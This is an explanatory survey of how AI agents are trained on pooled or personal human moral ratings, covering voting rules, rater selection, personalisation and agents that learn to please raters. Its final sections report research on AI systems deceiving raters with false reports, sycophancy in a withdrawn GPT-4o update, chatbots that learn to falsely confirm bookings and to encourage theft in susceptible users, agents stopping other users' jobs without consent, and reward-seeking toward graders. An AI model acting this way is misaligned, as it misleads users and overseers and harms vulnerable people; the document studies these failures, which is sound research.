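**The mean** takes account of how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to pooled ratings by least squares learns the mean. One defence of using it comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Suppose people and the agent all follow the standard axioms of expected utility and share the same beliefs about the facts, and the agent prefers whatever everyone prefers. Then the agent must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, because someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be should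 treat each as equally likely.

But five-point ratings aren't utilities. If "very wrong" were worth −1.4 instead of −2, the mean for taking the bread would be +0.04 and would no longer show disapproval. Raters can also gain by exaggerating when their ratings are averaged. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If she is honest, the average is 5. If she gives it 0, the average is 4, which is closer to her 3. The median, or middle rating, is 6 whatever she does, so she has no reason to exaggerate. But the median also ignores how strongly people feel, and for taking the bread it is +1.

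**Majority rule** gives everyone an equal vote, and when there are only two options nobody gains by voting dishonestly. It also works well for questions of fact, such as whether the owner is in the room, if raters are usually right and make their mistakes independently. But people who aren't harmed by an action can outvote those who are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most annotators don't notice antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, a system that learns from their pooled labels will almost certainly cause harm.

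Majority preferences can also contradict each other, even when each person's preferences are consistent. Most people may prefer A to B, most may prefer B to C, and most may prefer C to A. Conitzer and colleagues give an example of this with 23 voters, where three well-known voting rules pick three different winners from the same ballots. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any method of combining rankings of three or more options must either let one person decide everything or violate at least one of a few modest conditions.

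Developers often use majority rule without calling it that. Halpern and colleagues note that many reduce several people's answers about each pair to the majority's choice before training. In HuMAL, the threshold for blocking an action could have a similar effect. If HuMAL's prior learned from the good/bad labels of all 100 people, its estimate that taking the bread is bad would settle at about 0.4, the share who object. A threshold of 0.5 would let the agent take the bread, as majority rule would, while a threshold of 0.3 would let any minority larger than 30% block an action. An engineer who tunes the threshold to get the best game score therefore also decides how large a minority must be to block an action.

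**The Borda count** is an 18th-century voting rule, and many chatbot developers use it without having chosen it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the standard way of training a reward model on pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count:

Borda(a) = average, over the other options b, of the share of people who prefer a to b

Training adjusts the scores until each option's predicted average win rate equals its win rate in the data. An option with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores end up in the same order as the actual win rates. This assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each option any score. Real reward models are more constrained, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such models can rank two options in the wrong order even when everyone agrees on the right one.

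Defenders of the Borda count like that it favours widely acceptable compromises over divisive options. It also uses only each person's ranking of the options, so nobody gains influence by giving extreme ratings. Critics reply that it favours bland options. Adding a near copy of an option can also change the result. Taking the bread would beat asking by 60% to 40% if those were the only options. Adding the option of shouting for the owner puts asking ahead, even though shouting is nobody's first choice, because everyone prefers asking to shouting and the count includes those extra wins. Near copies are a practical problem in text games, where "take bread" and "get bread" may be the same act and a language model may propose both.

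A more serious objection is that the Borda count ignores how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The poorer students badly need this information, but a chatbot trained on pooled comparisons would learn to leave it out. A chatbot trained on ratings fitted by least squares would learn to include it, if the poorer students' ratings showed how much they need it. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can always recover the mean from comparisons alone. Choosing between ratings and comparisons therefore also means choosing a voting rule.

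**Protecting the worst-off group** is the aim of Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Their method first gives each group its own reward model. If nobody knows who belongs to which group, the program assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains the models on their new members, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. It then looks for the policy π with the highest value of:

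minimum over groups u of Fᵤ(π)

Here Fᵤ(π) is the average score that group u's reward model gives to the policy's behaviour, minus a penalty for moving far from the original model. At each training step, the program finds the group with the lowest Fᵤ(π) and improves the policy for that group.

The researchers first showed what happens without this protection. They trained a single reward model on choices from two groups of simulated users, and varied the groups' relative sizes:

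| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a minority does worse than chance once the other group is twice its size. In tests with three pairs of groups, chatbots trained on data split 10:1 between majority and minority beat the original chatbot only 45–46% of the time by the minority's standards. With MaxMin-RLHF, they did so 56–60% of the time, and the majority did about as well as before.

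These results are encouraging, but GPT-4 simulated the users, and the evaluation used only 50 prompts. In one experiment, the two groups' preferences were also compatible, since the majority wanted positive film reviews, the minority wanted short ones, and a review can be both. But no action can satisfy both someone who thinks the player must take the bread and someone who thinks he must not. *MPO* (2025) adds that the method requires a lot of computation and that its training can be unstable.

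The moral case for the rule is the egalitarian view that a policy should be judged by how it treats the people it treats worst. In the bread example, the rule and the mean both favour asking. With only ten objectors, the mean would favour taking the bread, by 0.7 to 0.1, while the worst-off rule would still favour asking. This protects a small group with a serious complaint, but it gives the same power to a small group that objects to nearly everything. The rule also requires scores that mean the same thing in every group, which is easier to achieve with ratings than with comparisons because "neutral" is a labelled point on the rating scale.

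For an agent that can harm other people, it seems reasonable to start with the mean of carefully anchored ratings and rule out any action that a sizeable group objects to more strongly than a set limit. Someone still has to decide what counts as a sizeable group.

### Who the raters are

A rule can only combine the ratings it gets, so the choice of raters can matter as much as the choice of rule. Researchers have mostly recruited paid annotators through platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. The workers in the Jiminy Cricket study earned about $8 an hour. Seventy per cent were white, and 66% called themselves liberal or moderately liberal, compared with 27% on the conservative side. If liberals and conservatives judge insults to a king differently, for instance, an agent trained on this group's ratings would mostly learn the liberal view.

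Researchers can check for such effects using datasets that record who gave each rating. For DICES, released in 2023, more than a hundred people rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. PRISM, from 2024, links the ratings of 1,500 people in 75 countries to information about their backgrounds. Chakraborty and colleagues cite the work on DICES among their evidence that preferences vary widely with race, age and gender. These differences are averages, though, and a rater's age or race is a poor guide to what she thinks about a particular theft. Both datasets also cover conversations rather than agents' actions.

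Users know better than paid annotators what they want from a system, but they may differ from the people it affects. As in the Pell Grant example, the most numerous users can outweigh those with the most to lose. With an agent that acts in the world, some of the people affected may not be users at all, such as the kitchen's owner, who has the most at stake but isn't playing the game.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest giving more weight to the people a harm would affect most, partly because those people tend to know more about it. They would sometimes go further and allow a veto. Copyright holders, for example, might deserve one over a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, even if most users would enjoy it. Conitzer and colleagues add that small children and animals would need someone to represent them.

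The developer who writes the rating guidelines makes moral choices before anyone rates an action. The Jiminy Cricket list puts lying and burning money at the same severity and counts gambling as a mild harm to oneself. An annotator who thinks gambling is harmless would have to ignore that view to follow the list. High agreement among trained annotators may therefore show only that they follow the same guidelines.

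Some AI companies have invited the public to help write the rules for their models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them, and then trained a model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from several countries to judge chatbot answers, and compared their views with its written rules. Both exercises let people influence the rules and not just apply them, but the company still chose the participants and the questions, and decided what to do with the answers.

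In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) want users to have a more active role. They object that merging crowd workers' judgements into one reward signal hides disagreement and treats users as mere sources of data. In four workshops, 12 researchers discussed diaries of times when a chatbot's behaviour had seemed wrong to them. The participants mostly described these as unexpected answers or as breakdowns in a task or a social exchange, and less often as abstract ethical violations. All 12 came from the organisers' academic networks, so the study can't show what most users want, but it can suggest ways for users to take part. It also suggests that a five-point moral scale would miss many of the problems users notice.

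### What would make the result legitimate?

Even a well-chosen group of raters needs the authority to decide how an agent treats everyone else. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that finding the true moral theory wouldn't provide that authority. People with reasonable but different beliefs would still reject the theory, so building it into a powerful technology would force it on them. Gabriel instead looks for a fair way to choose principles for people who will continue to disagree, and considers several approaches.

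One approach is to look for principles that people already accept for their own different reasons, such as basic human rights. An agent could then refuse to do whatever raters of every outlook call wrong. Few people would object to this, but it would leave most hard cases unsettled. For example, raters of every outlook may condemn killing a guard for fun but disagree about taking the bread. Gabriel also warns that people who all endorse "fairness" may mean different things by it. Ratings of particular acts would reveal these hidden disagreements.

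Another approach uses the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment about what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. A rater could judge the kitchen scene as if she didn't know whether she would be the hungry traveller or the owner. Gabriel suggests that people in this position might favour principles that protect the worst-off. In a later essay, Gabriel argues that AI systems that help shape society's basic institutions must meet a standard of public justification and must be judged with particular attention to their effects on the worst-off. But real raters know who they are, and asking them to imagine otherwise may not change their answers much.

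Gabriel is more doubtful about adding up people's views. Individual preferences are often inconsistent, Arrow's theorem and similar results limit every method of combining rankings, and no voting rule can determine who should have a vote.

Conitzer and colleagues are more hopeful about social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual views into collective decisions. They argue that developers should combine raters' views openly, since any system that learns from several people already combines them somehow. In one of their proposals, a model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. The developer then simulates ratings from a representative sample of the population and combines them by a stated rule. This lets the developer correct for an unbalanced group of raters, or change the rule, without collecting new ratings. But the predictions would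 probably be least reliable for groups that gave few ratings, where the correction matters most.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, not people's preferences, whether one person's or everyone's combined. When annotators judge whether an answer is harmless, they are applying a standard rather than reporting what they would like for themselves, so their ratings are evidence of how the standard applies. On this view, a combining rule is only a tool for interpreting that evidence, and a designer may give more weight to raters who understand the harm better.

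This fits moral ratings well, since "very wrong" is a judgement about the act rather than a wish. It also explains why people disagree about how to weight raters. Better-informed raters should count for more if ratings are evidence, but each person has an equal claim if ratings are votes on rules that everyone must live under. For many acts, ratings are partly evidence and partly votes. For example, the owner knows best what losing her lunch would mean, but that doesn't entitle her to decide alone whether hunger can excuse theft.

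People's views still have to be combined under this objection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards, and those people will disagree too. Halpern and colleagues similarly point out that when a chatbot follows a written list of principles, someone has to combine people's views to write the list and then settle conflicts between the principles. Negotiation has one advantage over a formula, because people can give reasons and change their minds, which a rating from −2 to +2 doesn't allow.

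Developers could instead build several agents, each trained by people who broadly agree, or even one for each person. Conitzer and colleagues compare the problem to a group choosing a restaurant, where people with very different tastes may do better to split up. This works when an agent's actions affect only the people who trained it. It doesn't help the owner of the kitchen, who is left without her lunch however many strangers trained the agent.

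## Training an agent to one person's values

An agent that learns from a single rater needs no rule for combining ratings. Shi and colleagues designed HuMAL so that each rater's labels train only that rater's own agent, and they describe the method as adaptable to different personal values, meaning an individual's moral standards. Two people with different standards can judge the same act in the same scene differently.

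### HuMAL's test with four people

Shi recruited four people who lived in an English-speaking country but came from different cultural backgrounds. Each trained an agent on Zork I, from the beginning of the game, with ratings on the five-point scale. All four people then judged all four agents. The immorality score combines how often and how severely a person rated an agent's acts as wrong, averaged over the last 50 episodes of training.

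| Agent | Completion (%) | Immorality according to its trainer | Immorality according to the other three, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.72 | 0.97 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 9.85 | 1.17 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 9.72 | 1.04 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 9.74 | 1.13 | 1.93 |
| Average | 9.76 | 1.07 | 1.88 |

Trainers scored their own agents 43% lower than outsiders did, and lenient raters can't explain the difference. Each participant trained one agent and was an outsider for the other three, so a generous rater would lower both averages equally. Chance is also an unlikely explanation if, as Shi writes, each participant consistently scored their own agent lower than the others'. If that means each participant gave their own agent the lowest of their four scores, random scoring would produce this result about once in 256 tries.

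Trainers may have scored their own agents higher because the agents had learned their standards, or simply because they had trained them. Shi doesn't report hiding which agent was whose. The gap between the trainer's score and the outsiders' score ranges only from 0.75 to 0.84 across the agents. A general fondness for one's own agent would produce even gaps like these. If the participants had held very different values, some pairs would probably have agreed more than others, making the gaps less even. This is weak evidence, though, because each outside score averages three people and Shi doesn't report the individual scores.

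It is also unclear how the participants did the scoring. Each person could have had to score up to 20,000 actions, since there were four agents with 50 episodes each and up to 100 commands per episode. If the program reused ratings from training whenever an action recurred, the trainers' scores would partly measure how well each agent fitted the ratings it had learned from.

The four agents' completion differed by only 0.13 percentage points, or less than half a point out of Zork I's 350. Shi takes this as a sign that HuMAL can accommodate different values without losing progress. But the agents may also have behaved much alike. A player needs to steal a lantern to get further in the game, so an agent that had learned not to steal it should have had much lower completion than the others. None did, so all four probably made the same choice about the lantern, where values and progress conflict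 most clearly.

The experiment did not include an agent trained on all four people's ratings. Such an agent would have had about four times as many ratings to learn from, and all four people might have preferred it to their own agents. Training and scoring took place in the same game. Shi writes in the thesis abstract that the preferences HuMAL infers generalise to new contexts, but didn't test the personalised agents in a second game. An agent may have learned that its trainer objects to certain acts in the opening rooms of Zork I without learning what she objects to in general.

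A stronger test would use playthroughs from a new game, remove anything that identifies the agent, and mix in playthroughs by an agent trained on the pooled ratings. If people still preferred their own agents, favouritism couldn't be the reason.

### Letting people give their reasons

In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) compared models of individuals with a model of everyone, and let people explain their judgments. Their system talks with a person about one value, such as respect, and a language model then uses the conversation to judge new behaviour. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a later paper on the same studies, calls the result a verbal reward model.

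The program first sorts more than 1,000 recorded runs of an agent into clusters and shows the person the most typical run from each. She writes one to three sentences on whether the agent behaved respectfully and why. A language model then lists the features she seems to be relying on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests others, such as whether it picks up garbage. She replies and can revise her earlier explanations.

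Next, the program looks for a run that it can't judge confidently. If p₁ is the probability it gives to "respectful" and p₀ the probability it gives to "disrespectful", then:

uncertainty = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02. The person explains the most uncertain run, and her answer is added to the conversation. The finished reward model is a language model that takes the whole conversation and a text version of a new run as input, and outputs 1 for respectful or 0 for disrespectful.

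In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged respect in the game with four orchards. In the second, nine people judged dilemmas in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve, with each choice harming different people or animals. Within each study, every participant labelled the same 50 examples after the conversation. The researchers used 30 to train simple neural networks for comparison and kept 20 for testing.

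| | Respect (21 people) | Self-driving car (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy of the verbal reward model | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy of a similar model without the reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |
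| Average length of the conversation | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |

The accuracy figures for respect give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful runs, so guessing would score 50%. People disagreed so much about respect that a network trained with all 630 training labels did no better than guessing, while networks trained with 30 labels from one person did better. This is better evidence for personal models than HuMAL's test, because the models predicted labels for runs they had not learned from, and nobody was judging their own agent. In the car study, people agreed more, and pooling their labels did little harm. When the networks worked from pictures of the dilemmas, pooling raised accuracy from 67% to 77%.

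The conversation needed few examples, four in the first study and six in the second, but it didn't save time. At the participants' pace, labelling 30 examples took about eight minutes in the first study and seven in the second. For respect, the conversation took twice as long as labelling but gave a more accurate model. For the car, it took more than twice as long and gave a less accurate model. The two studies used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, which are now several generations old. A current model would probably make better use of the same conversation.

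Blair and colleagues credit reflection with the gains of 9 and 12 percentage points over the model without it. But the verbal reward model was also given more text from each person, and participants labelled the test examples after the conversation. If the conversation had changed someone's idea of respect, her first explanations were out of date, and a model that relied on them would do worse. The researchers didn't train any agents with these reward models, and a model that is wrong about a third of the time could teach an agent many bad habits.

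The explanations show how much a bare rating leaves out. Participants used 12 features to judge respect. One participant looked only at whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each, and only two people used the same set. Some thought entering a neighbour's orchard was fine if the neighbour had intruded first. Others cared whether the agent cleared garbage before it picked apples. These judgements depend on the order of several moves. HuMAL stores each rating with only the previous text, the last command and the current text, so it couldn't learn that an act was fair retaliation for something ten moves earlier.

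### Describing a person by numbers

Another approach describes a person by how much weight she gives to each of several named values. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward for person j as:

Rⱼ(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + …

Here R₁ measures how well an action serves the first value, R₂ does the same for the second, and the person's weights w are positive and add up to 1. Suppose that taking the bread scores −1 for respecting property and +0.8 for preserving life. Someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 rates it −0.46 overall, and someone with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 rates it +0.26. They agree on how the act scores on each value but disagree about which value matters more, and their overall ratings alone would not reveal this.

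The program learns the weights and the value scores from comparisons. Each person looks at two runs and says which is better overall and which serves each value better. The program then groups people with similar weights and trains a policy for each group.

The researchers tested this with simulated people in two small worlds. In one, a firefighter has to balance professional practice against saving lives above all else, and in the other, a car has to balance reaching its destination against safety and comfort. The learned groups matched 97% of held-out overall comparisons in the first world and 91% in the second. But the second world contained 14 value systems, which the program merged into four to six groups, so it fitted types of people more than individuals. Each simulated person also supplied 300 or 400 answers before the agent began to train. The same team's earlier paper, *Learning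 the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), used real-world data, but its method covers only single decisions.

Weights on values are easy to read and change. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) describes a household agent with adjustable weights on seven values. If its owner shifts weight from pleasure to looking after the home, the agent plays fewer games and cleans the kitchen more. An owner who trains an agent by rating its actions can't adjust its values this directly.

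The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends this assumption on the grounds that it makes people's weights comparable. Yet the 21 people in the orchard study, all from one university, disagreed widely about what a single value meant. If two people mean different things by "respect", giving each person a weight for it hides their disagreement. Fixed weights also can't express a rule such as "only if the neighbour did it first". Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave value systems that depend on context to future work.

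Answering a questionnaire takes much less work. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses one with 57 short descriptions of people. The user rates how similar each person is to her, from 1 to 6, and her answers give a score for each of 19 values relative to her own average. When she asks for advice, a language model rates each value's relevance to her question as 0, 0.5 or 1. The program multiplies this rating by her score for the value, so a value that is irrelevant to the question has no effect on the answer, even if she cares about it deeply. It then steers the answer towards the two values with the highest results.

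The researchers tested 152 real people's profiles on invented dilemmas and measured how well the ranking of values in each answer matched the user's own ranking. A score of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match:

| What the language model received | Match with the user's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation | 0.13 |
| All 19 value scores, described in words | 0.29 |
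| The most relevant values for the question | 0.37 |
| The same values, plus extra training for each value | 0.52 |

Demographic details were almost useless, which supports asking people about their values directly. But another language model judged these answers, and human readers noticed a much smaller change. When the program supplied only the relevant values, without extra training, readers rated the presence of the targeted values at 4.62 out of 6, compared with 4.44 for ordinary answers. The method also worked worst for people who put power, status or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that language models' cautious and helpful defaults make it harder for them to reflect these priorities.

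A questionnaire can't say which acts are wrong. It may show that someone cares more about security than pleasure, but not whether she would let a starving player take the bread. The four methods therefore collect quite different information:

| Method | What the person does | What it can express | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings in HuMAL | Rates about 1,050 acts | A verdict on a particular act, even without a reason | One game, no blinding |
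| Dialogue | Explains four to six examples and responds to suggestions | Reasons, exceptions and the order of events | No agent trained |
| Value weights | Makes hundreds of comparisons | Which value gives way when two conflict | Only simulated people for sequences of actions |
| Questionnaire | Answers 57 questions | General priorities for situations nobody has rated | Advice, not actions |

### A settled value or a passing reaction?

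A rating records what someone thought at one moment. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* draws on psychology to argue that people often have no preference about an unfamiliar situation until they think it through. Interviews from the orchard study fit this view. Many participants began with a simple rule, such as staying within one's own orchard, and refined it after they saw awkward examples or read the program's suggestions. Seven of the 21 went back to revise their explanations. Only one of the nine people in the car study did so, and another said their rules had stayed the same throughout.

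Poole and Jahanbakhsh, by contrast, treat values as stable principles that hold across situations. Both views can be right, because a person can hold a settled value without having worked out how it applies in a particular case. A woman may have valued respect all her life, for example, without ever having considered whether clearing a neighbour's garbage uninvited is kind or intrusive.

HuMAL doesn't prompt its rater to reflect, and she can't correct her early ratings if she changes her mind. A designer could instead let her practise on varied scenes and start training the agent only once her answers had settled.

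Reflection can also be dangerous, because a program that suggests features may lead people to adopt ones they didn't already care about. Some participants said that the suggestions made them think about respect in new ways. The studies can't show whether these people had found a better way to state their own view or had adopted the language model's. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people different suggestions and asking for their judgements again some weeks later. If those judgements depended on which suggestions people had received, their "personal" values would come partly from the program.

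People also can't always give reasons. One participant in the car study relied on "vibes" in three or four hard cases. A rating can record such a judgement, but someone asked for reasons may invent them. It seems best to collect quick ratings for most acts and ask for reasons when ratings conflict or the model can't predict them.

### When one person's values harm other people

An agent can fit its trainer's values perfectly and still treat others badly. HuMAL's only standard is its moral prior, which the trainer's ratings change. If a trainer keeps rating theft as "right", the agent learns that theft is acceptable. In the four-person test, everyone else rated the agents about 75% more immoral than their own trainers did. This may be a mild form of the same problem, if trainers gave lower scores because the agents had learned their values.

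There is still a good case for personalisation. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), a taxonomy of benefits and risks for language models, points out that it gives people more control over the technology they use. It also spares people with minority values from accepting the values of the majority or of a company's staff. The risks include confirming people's biases, dividing society into groups that no longer share information, and helping users who want to do harm. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) adds that the benefits may go mainly to people with technical skills. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that answers tailored to a person's values are also likely to persuade her more, so others could use a profile of her values to manipulate her. They want users to be able to withdraw consent and to know when an answer is tailored to them. A personalised agent may also flatter its owner.

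Most of these arguments concern chatbots. An agent that acts in the world can harm people more directly, even when nobody has bad values. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent to teams in which a single agent served everyone. In one test, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents achieved 30% of the best possible result and the single agent 64%. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run.

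Giving every agent the same instructions can fix some of this. In a test where agents booked urgent appointments at a full clinic, Opus 5 teams with a separate agent for each patient succeeded with 70.5% of patients, while the single agent succeeded with 84.3%. Instructing every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call raised the teams' success rate to 95.3%.

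### Shared bounds, personal choices

*Personalisation within bounds* proposes a similar division for values, with three levels. National rules would apply to every system, the organisation that provides a system could add its own restrictions, and users could adapt the system within the remaining space. In an agent like HuMAL, a designer could do this with two moral priors and block an action when:

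P_shared(a) > ξ_shared or P_personal(a) > ξ_personal

The owner's ratings would retrain only the personal prior, so she could add to the shared prior's prohibitions but not remove any. A vegetarian could teach a household agent not to cook meat, but a thief couldn't teach it to steal. Extra prohibitions seldom hurt anyone else, but they can if an owner teaches the agent to refuse help to people she dislikes. A filter that only blocks actions can't make the agent help them.

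One objection to personalising values within bounds is that someone has to set the bounds. Laws differ between countries, and some permit cruelty or forbid harmless acts. If a company sets the bounds, it again imposes its values on users, which personalisation was supposed to prevent. If the public does, someone has to combine the views of people who disagree. A short list of forbidden acts would leave most disputes open, and a long one would leave little room for personal values. Even with a short list, someone must decide how to interpret it, such as whether a ban on theft applies to games.

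Defenders of shared bounds can reply that people don't need to agree about every act, only about which decisions belong to the individual. A natural choice is the decisions that affect nobody else. That would make agreement easier, but it wouldn't end the argument, because people also disagree about whom an act affects, as the crowd workers' answers about the Jiminy Cricket scenes showed.

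## Agents that learn to please the rater

An agent can influence the person who rates its actions by changing how often she rates, which actions she notices and how kindly she judges them. Training on her ratings then favours whatever behaviour raises them, whether or not it matches her values.

### How an agent's behaviour changes the amount of feedback

People tend to lose interest in rating as training goes on. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, report that several studies of TAMER, which picks the action with the highest predicted rating, found plenty of feedback early in training and very little later. Bad habits that an agent picks up late may therefore go uncorrected.

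An agent can regain some of its trainer's attention by behaving worse. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had students train TAMER agents to play Tetris. In one version, when a trainer gave feedback less often, the agent chose more moves that it predicted the trainer would rate lower. Trainers of this agent gave more feedback overall. The researchers call the effect on the agents' skill unclear, although two later papers, one co-authored by Knox, summarise it as lower performance. The researchers programmed this misbehaviour, but an agent rewarded for the amount of feedback it received could learn it on its own.

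People who give more feedback can also give worse feedback. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015), Li, Whiteson and colleagues had 51 people train Tetris agents. Some saw a bar graph of the agent's uncertainty about its moves, some saw a graph of its performance over time, and the rest saw neither. Both graphs made people train longer and give more feedback. Compared with people who saw no graph, those who saw the performance graph trained better agents, while those who saw the uncertainty graph trained worse ones despite giving the most feedback. The program measured uncertainty by how much feedback it had received on similar moves, so trainers could shrink the bars with careless ratings. A counter showing how many acts a moral rater has left to rate might have the same effect.

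### Why training favours a good impression

Suppose the agent in the kitchen writes a short report after each scene, and the rater sees only the report. If it takes the stranger's lunch and writes "I took the food and water", she gives it −2. If it takes the lunch and writes "I tidied up the table", she gives it +1. If it leaves the food alone, she gives it 0. A language model varies its wording from one attempt to the next, and training makes the best-rated wording more common, so the agent can learn to deceive her without planning to. After enough rounds, it steals, reports that it tidied up, and gets better ratings than an honest agent.

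She could check some of the reports against what happened. If she checks a share q of them at random and gives −2 whenever she finds a theft, the falsely reported theft earns on average:

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−2) = 1 − 3q

This stays above 0, the rating for leaving the food alone, until she checks more than a third of all reports. A designer could make checks more effective by adding a penalty beyond the scale. If a false report were rated −20, checking one in 20 would be enough. But if the agent can tell which reports she will check, it can behave well in those scenes and steal in the others.

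HuMAL is less exposed to this problem because its rater reads the game's own text. But training still favours thefts that the moral prior fails to flag. If the game accepted "clear the table" as a way to take the food and the prior failed to flag it, the agent would learn to use that command, and the prior would never select it for the rater to rate.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The updated model was sycophantic, which means it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

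The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Earlier the same week, OpenAI had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

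User approval also helped the update pass its final checks. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. It had no test for sycophancy at that stage, and a trial that measures whether users are pleased can't show that a model has become too eager to please them.

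This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake. It doesn't include an experiment that removes only the thumbs-up reward, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy came from that reward.

### Models that treat susceptible users differently

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of user ratings by simulating the users. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training. In each round it held thousands of conversations, and in most settings another copy of the model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Training then used the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as examples to imitate and the bottom sixteenth as examples to avoid.

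Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users asked a chatbot therapist to approve of something harmful. One was a pharmacist with a gambling problem who was thinking of stealing medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot praised the plan, explained how to avoid notice and wrote, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

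The researchers then made only some of the therapist chatbot's users susceptible. These users gave high ratings for harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Each user had a short profile, and the profiles of susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice.

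The chatbot could single out susceptible users without being told they were gullible. In one version, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to treat users differently according to the colour they liked. In another, half the users were susceptible and all conversations began identically, so the chatbot could tell users apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

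Asking such a model for its reasons may not help. When Williams and colleagues let the trained therapist model reason in writing before it answered, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A rater who reads these explanations could become more convinced that the advice was kind.

No real people took part in the experiments, and some of the settings were artificial, such as a booking system that always failed. The experiments show that a model can learn during training to identify and exploit a small group of raters, but not how often this happens in products. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about a paid annotator, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A personal agent like HuMAL's, with a single rater, can learn that person's blind spots without a profile of her, because every rating comes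 from her.

### Does more training make a model side with its grader?

A model that does right because it expects a good rating behaves exactly like one that does right because it is right, as long as the rater rewards the right things. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training, and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

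To instil a belief, they had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that treated the belief as fact. They then trained the model under study on these documents. The documents described what the grader and others preferred, but never how AI models behaved, so the model couldn't just copy behaviour it had read about.

Changing one belief was not enough, because a model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite stories. In the first, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other story swaps these preferences. A model that serves its developers should be more honest in the first story, and a model that serves the grader should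 be more honest in the second.

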